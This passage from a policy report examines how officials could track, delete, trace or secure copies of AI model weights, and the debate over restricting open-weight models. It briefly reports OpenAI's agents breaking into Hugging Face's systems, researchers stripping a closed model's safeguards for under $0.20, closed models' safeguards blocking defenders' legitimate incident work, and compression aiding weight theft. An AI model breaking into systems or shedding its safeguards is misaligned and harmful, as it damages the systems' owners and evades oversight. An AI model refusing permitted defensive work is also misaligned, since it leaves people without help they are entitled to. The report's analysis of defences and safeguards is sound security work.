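Even perfect records at Hugging Face would cover only the first copy in each chain. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence lets anyone change the model and pass it on, according to Metro Libre's Spanish-language report *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. People had already done this with Kimi K3. One user stored its 96-part weights together with the description from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Another, GrEarl, offers a smaller, quantized version in *Kimi K3 GGUF*. People can also download models from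 other sites, such as China's ModelScope, or give each other copies on a drive.

Moonshot should still learn who the largest hosts are, if they comply with its licence. The licence requires a company to sign a separate agreement if it offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year. A government that wanted to influence how most people use the model could start with those agreements, although it would need Moonshot's or China's help to see them.

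### Why nobody can prove deletion

Suppose two students have stolen copies of Tidewell's weights, and a court orders both to delete them on Tuesday. The first student wipes the laptop holding the weights on Tuesday. The second does the same, but copies the weights to a spare drive on Monday. An official who watches both students on Tuesday sees the same program wipe both laptops. Because the evidence about them is identical, any procedure must either pass both students or fail both. Better wiping software can't solve this, because the second student made the copy before the software ran.

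Police could search the second student's home and find the drive. If they found nothing, though, the drive might be at a friend's house.

An official can confirm that someone has access to a model's weights by sending a fresh random number and asking for a hash of the weights combined with that number, which only someone with access to the file can compute. No equivalent test can show that someone doesn't have the file, because a person who has it can choose not to answer.

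British officials faced this problem in July 2013. Editors at The Guardian destroyed computers that held intelligence files leaked by Edward Snowden, while two technicians from the intelligence agency GCHQ watched. The editors had already told the government that other copies existed abroad.

Regulators often settle for a promise backed by a penalty. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Such a statement gives much less assurance when it comes from someone who has already stolen a model's weights than when it comes from a company whose executives fear prosecution.

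Cryptographers have found ways to prove deletion in narrower cases. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a test for small devices such as sensors. The verifier fills the device's whole memory with incompressible random data, then asks for a value that the device can compute only if it has stored all the data.

A verifier could run this test on a server with 1,100 gigabytes of memory that once held GLM-5.3-Flash. If the model's 640-gigabyte file were still there, only 460 gigabytes of the random data would fit, and the server could not give the right answer. The verifier has to know about all of the server's storage, including its disks, and make sure that the server gets no outside help during the test. A correct answer is then good evidence that this server no longer has the file, but it doesn't show whether someone made a copy the day before.

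Quantum physics allows a stronger guarantee of deletion, but only for data the recipient hasn't yet read. In a scheme that Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published in 2020, a sender encodes an encrypted message in quantum particles. The recipient can measure the particles in one way to read the message with a key sent later, or in another way to produce a certificate of deletion. Either measurement spoils the particles for the other, and nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a valid certificate means that the recipient can no longer read the message, even with the key. But AI chips work with ordinary data. To run a model, the recipient would first have to convert the weights into that form, and could then copy them like any other file.

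Sealed hardware is closer to practical use. The developer encrypts the weights, and only a tamper-resistant chip can use the key. Erasing the key makes the encrypted copy useless, wherever it is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes designs that would also prevent anyone from cloning a sealed program. In tests of one design, Keyfort, programs moved safely between machines in 0.7 seconds, but they carried at most 16 kilobytes of data. A one-terabyte model is about 60 million times larger.

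This approach works only if the seal resists attack and no unencrypted copy of the weights has ever existed elsewhere. The second condition fails for every open-weight model, and for any private model whose developer kept an unencrypted backup.

### Linking a copy to its source

An official who finds a suspicious file can try to identify the model it came from, most simply by comparing the file's hash with the original's. A match is practically conclusive. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, as does a routine conversion such as GrEarl's quantized version of Kimi K3, so a mismatch is no evidence that the two models are unrelated.

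Researchers use statistical tests to identify altered copies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only the models' answers. The researchers give the same prompts to a suspect model and its supposed parent, and count how often the two produce the same next word. Unrelated models also agree quite often, since nearly all would complete "the capital of France is" in the same way. The researchers therefore also compare the suspect with unrelated control models, and report a match only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with the controls. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models.

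The risk of a false match grows with the number of candidate parent models. If each comparison has a 5% chance of error and there are 20 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. Nikolic and colleagues correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more candidates. They also report no match if the most similar model is one of the controls.

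An examiner who has both sets of weights can do better, because training starts from random numbers and traces of them survive in the finished model. The main tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compare two models part by part, then repeat the comparison after shuffling the parts of one of them. If the models began from separate random numbers, the original order should show no more similarity than the shuffled ones. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, and they still worked when one model had been fine-tuned at length. They establish whether two models share a starting point, so they would not settle whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers.

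Officials will often see only the answers of a suspect's model, because its weights are on someone else's server. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the sets of words that two models rank as most likely to come next. Given one related pair of models and one unrelated pair, it scored the related pair higher 85.9% of the time. This figure stayed between 82% and 90% when the researchers left out one family of models at a time. On a smaller group of 26 models, it was 94.2%, compared with 76.5% for an older method based on the words' probabilities. Officials could use these scores to decide which model to examine first, but the scores are much too weak as evidence to convict anyone.

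*Stemma*, another method from 2026, is designed to be more robust. Adapting a model or giving it new instructions can change the exact wording of its answers, so *Stemma* compares the broader regions of inputs that lead a model to the same decision. It separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods, across several model families and kinds of adaptation.

Even a more accurate test would produce many false matches if officials used it on every model they could find. With a false-match rate of 1%, screening 300,000 unrelated models for descent from Tidewell's would wrongly flag 3,000 of them.

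A correct match does not identify the holder either. If a test links an anonymous chatbot to Kimi K3.1 Pro, officials learn that its operator has a copy of a file that anyone could download. Moonshot, the model's developer, doesn't know who the operator is. Officials would do better to ask the company that hosts the chatbot who pays the bill, which doesn't require the test. The test is more useful in court, where it can help prove that a known suspect's model came from a stolen one.

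A developer that puts a slightly different hidden mark in each copy it hands out can find out whose copy leaked, but not who has it now. Mensch said the leaked Miqu file was watermarked and came from an early customer's employee. Such marks suit a private model with a dozen authorised custodians.

### Guarding the machines and the file

Since officials cannot list the copies, they could register the places that store or run them, an approach that is most promising for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight, according to IT之家, which is too much for the 1,100 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H200 chips. Running it comfortably would take at least two such servers, which most people would have to rent. With a register of data centres and checks on their customers, officials would know which companies to ask about who was running a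 model. But two rented servers are a small order for a large cloud company, and many useful models fit on a home computer.

Gomes would go further and build the register into the chips. Very capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would report regularly to a licensing authority and lose some of its abilities if it missed a report. This would give officials an automatic record of running copies. It would require the cooperation of a few chip companies, chiefly Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, and careful limits on what the reports contained. Older chips would keep working for years, and people could still run published weights on them.

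A private model is easier to protect because its developer can secure the weights before anyone takes them. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 kinds of attack on weights and set out five levels of security. They judged that the highest level, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments, was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies. A developer can start with cheaper steps, such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer employees access.

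One of the best protections is a cap on outgoing data, which works because weights are far larger than the answers a model produces. Suppose Tidewell's servers send out a million thousand-word answers a day. At about 6 kilobytes each, they total 6 gigabytes. If the company caps outgoing data at 12 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all of the spare 6 gigabytes every day would need about 167 days to remove a one-terabyte file, instead of 13 minutes. Tidewell would have a good chance of noticing in that time.

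Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025. A company that serves billions of answers has to cap each group of servers separately, because a terabyte would be too small a share of its total traffic to notice. The cap also has to leave a wide margin. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression can make the stolen file much smaller.

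A law can also impose duties when weights are stolen or transferred. It could require developers to report any theft immediately, even if it had harmed no one, which New York does not require. The report would come too late to prevent copying, but hosting companies could be warned to look out for the model. A duty to record every authorised transfer, like the rule for dangerous pathogens, would give officials a list of lawful custodians. After the first leak, the list would no longer cover everyone who held the weights, as happened with Meta's, but investigators would still know whom to question.

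For a private model, spending on security will probably achieve more than spending on any kind of register. Once a developer has published a model, neither security nor limits on outgoing data can contain it.

### Does restricting open weights make anyone safer?

Some people would therefore restrict the publication of weights. Policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to prohibit the models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the signatories accepted that the models carry real risks but argued that the models help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

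When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This required submitting real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. The team finished in hours work that would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords to an outside provider.

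Gomes argues that restrictions may move risks instead of reducing them. Most countries cannot train frontier models, so without open weights their companies and governments would depend on foreign cloud services. Some users would turn to unofficial copies or to providers in countries with weaker rules. Officials would then see less of what people do than they see now, when much of the activity takes place on a few public sites. Gomes adds that closed models can also be tampered with. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove the safeguards of one of its closed models for less than $0.20.

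A closed developer can act on misuse when it finds it. OpenAI could close the account of a customer who removed a model's safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. Moonshot could not cut off someone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own servers, and attackers can use GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face's staff did. Closed developers could also solve much of the defenders' problem by giving incident responders vetted access in advance, as Anthropic did with its partners for Mythos 5.

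Gomes's evidence that restrictions backfire is also indirect, because it concerns smuggled chips and employees who use banned chatbots at work rather than government restrictions on weights. The argument is still persuasive against making people register before downloading a model that is already public, since they could get the same file from another site or a friend. It is much weaker against testing a new model before its release, when no copies are circulating.

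One country acting alone would gain limited time from such a rule. If American developers had to hold back a model, a Chinese developer might publish one as good within three to nine months. That delay could be long enough to fix the most serious software flaws the model can find, but it would not permanently keep the capability from becoming public.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants more American open models, proposes giving leading laboratories legal protection to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

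A developer can also publish a model that is deliberately weaker at dangerous tasks. Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which reduced its score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Metro Libre. The reduction is modest, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further.
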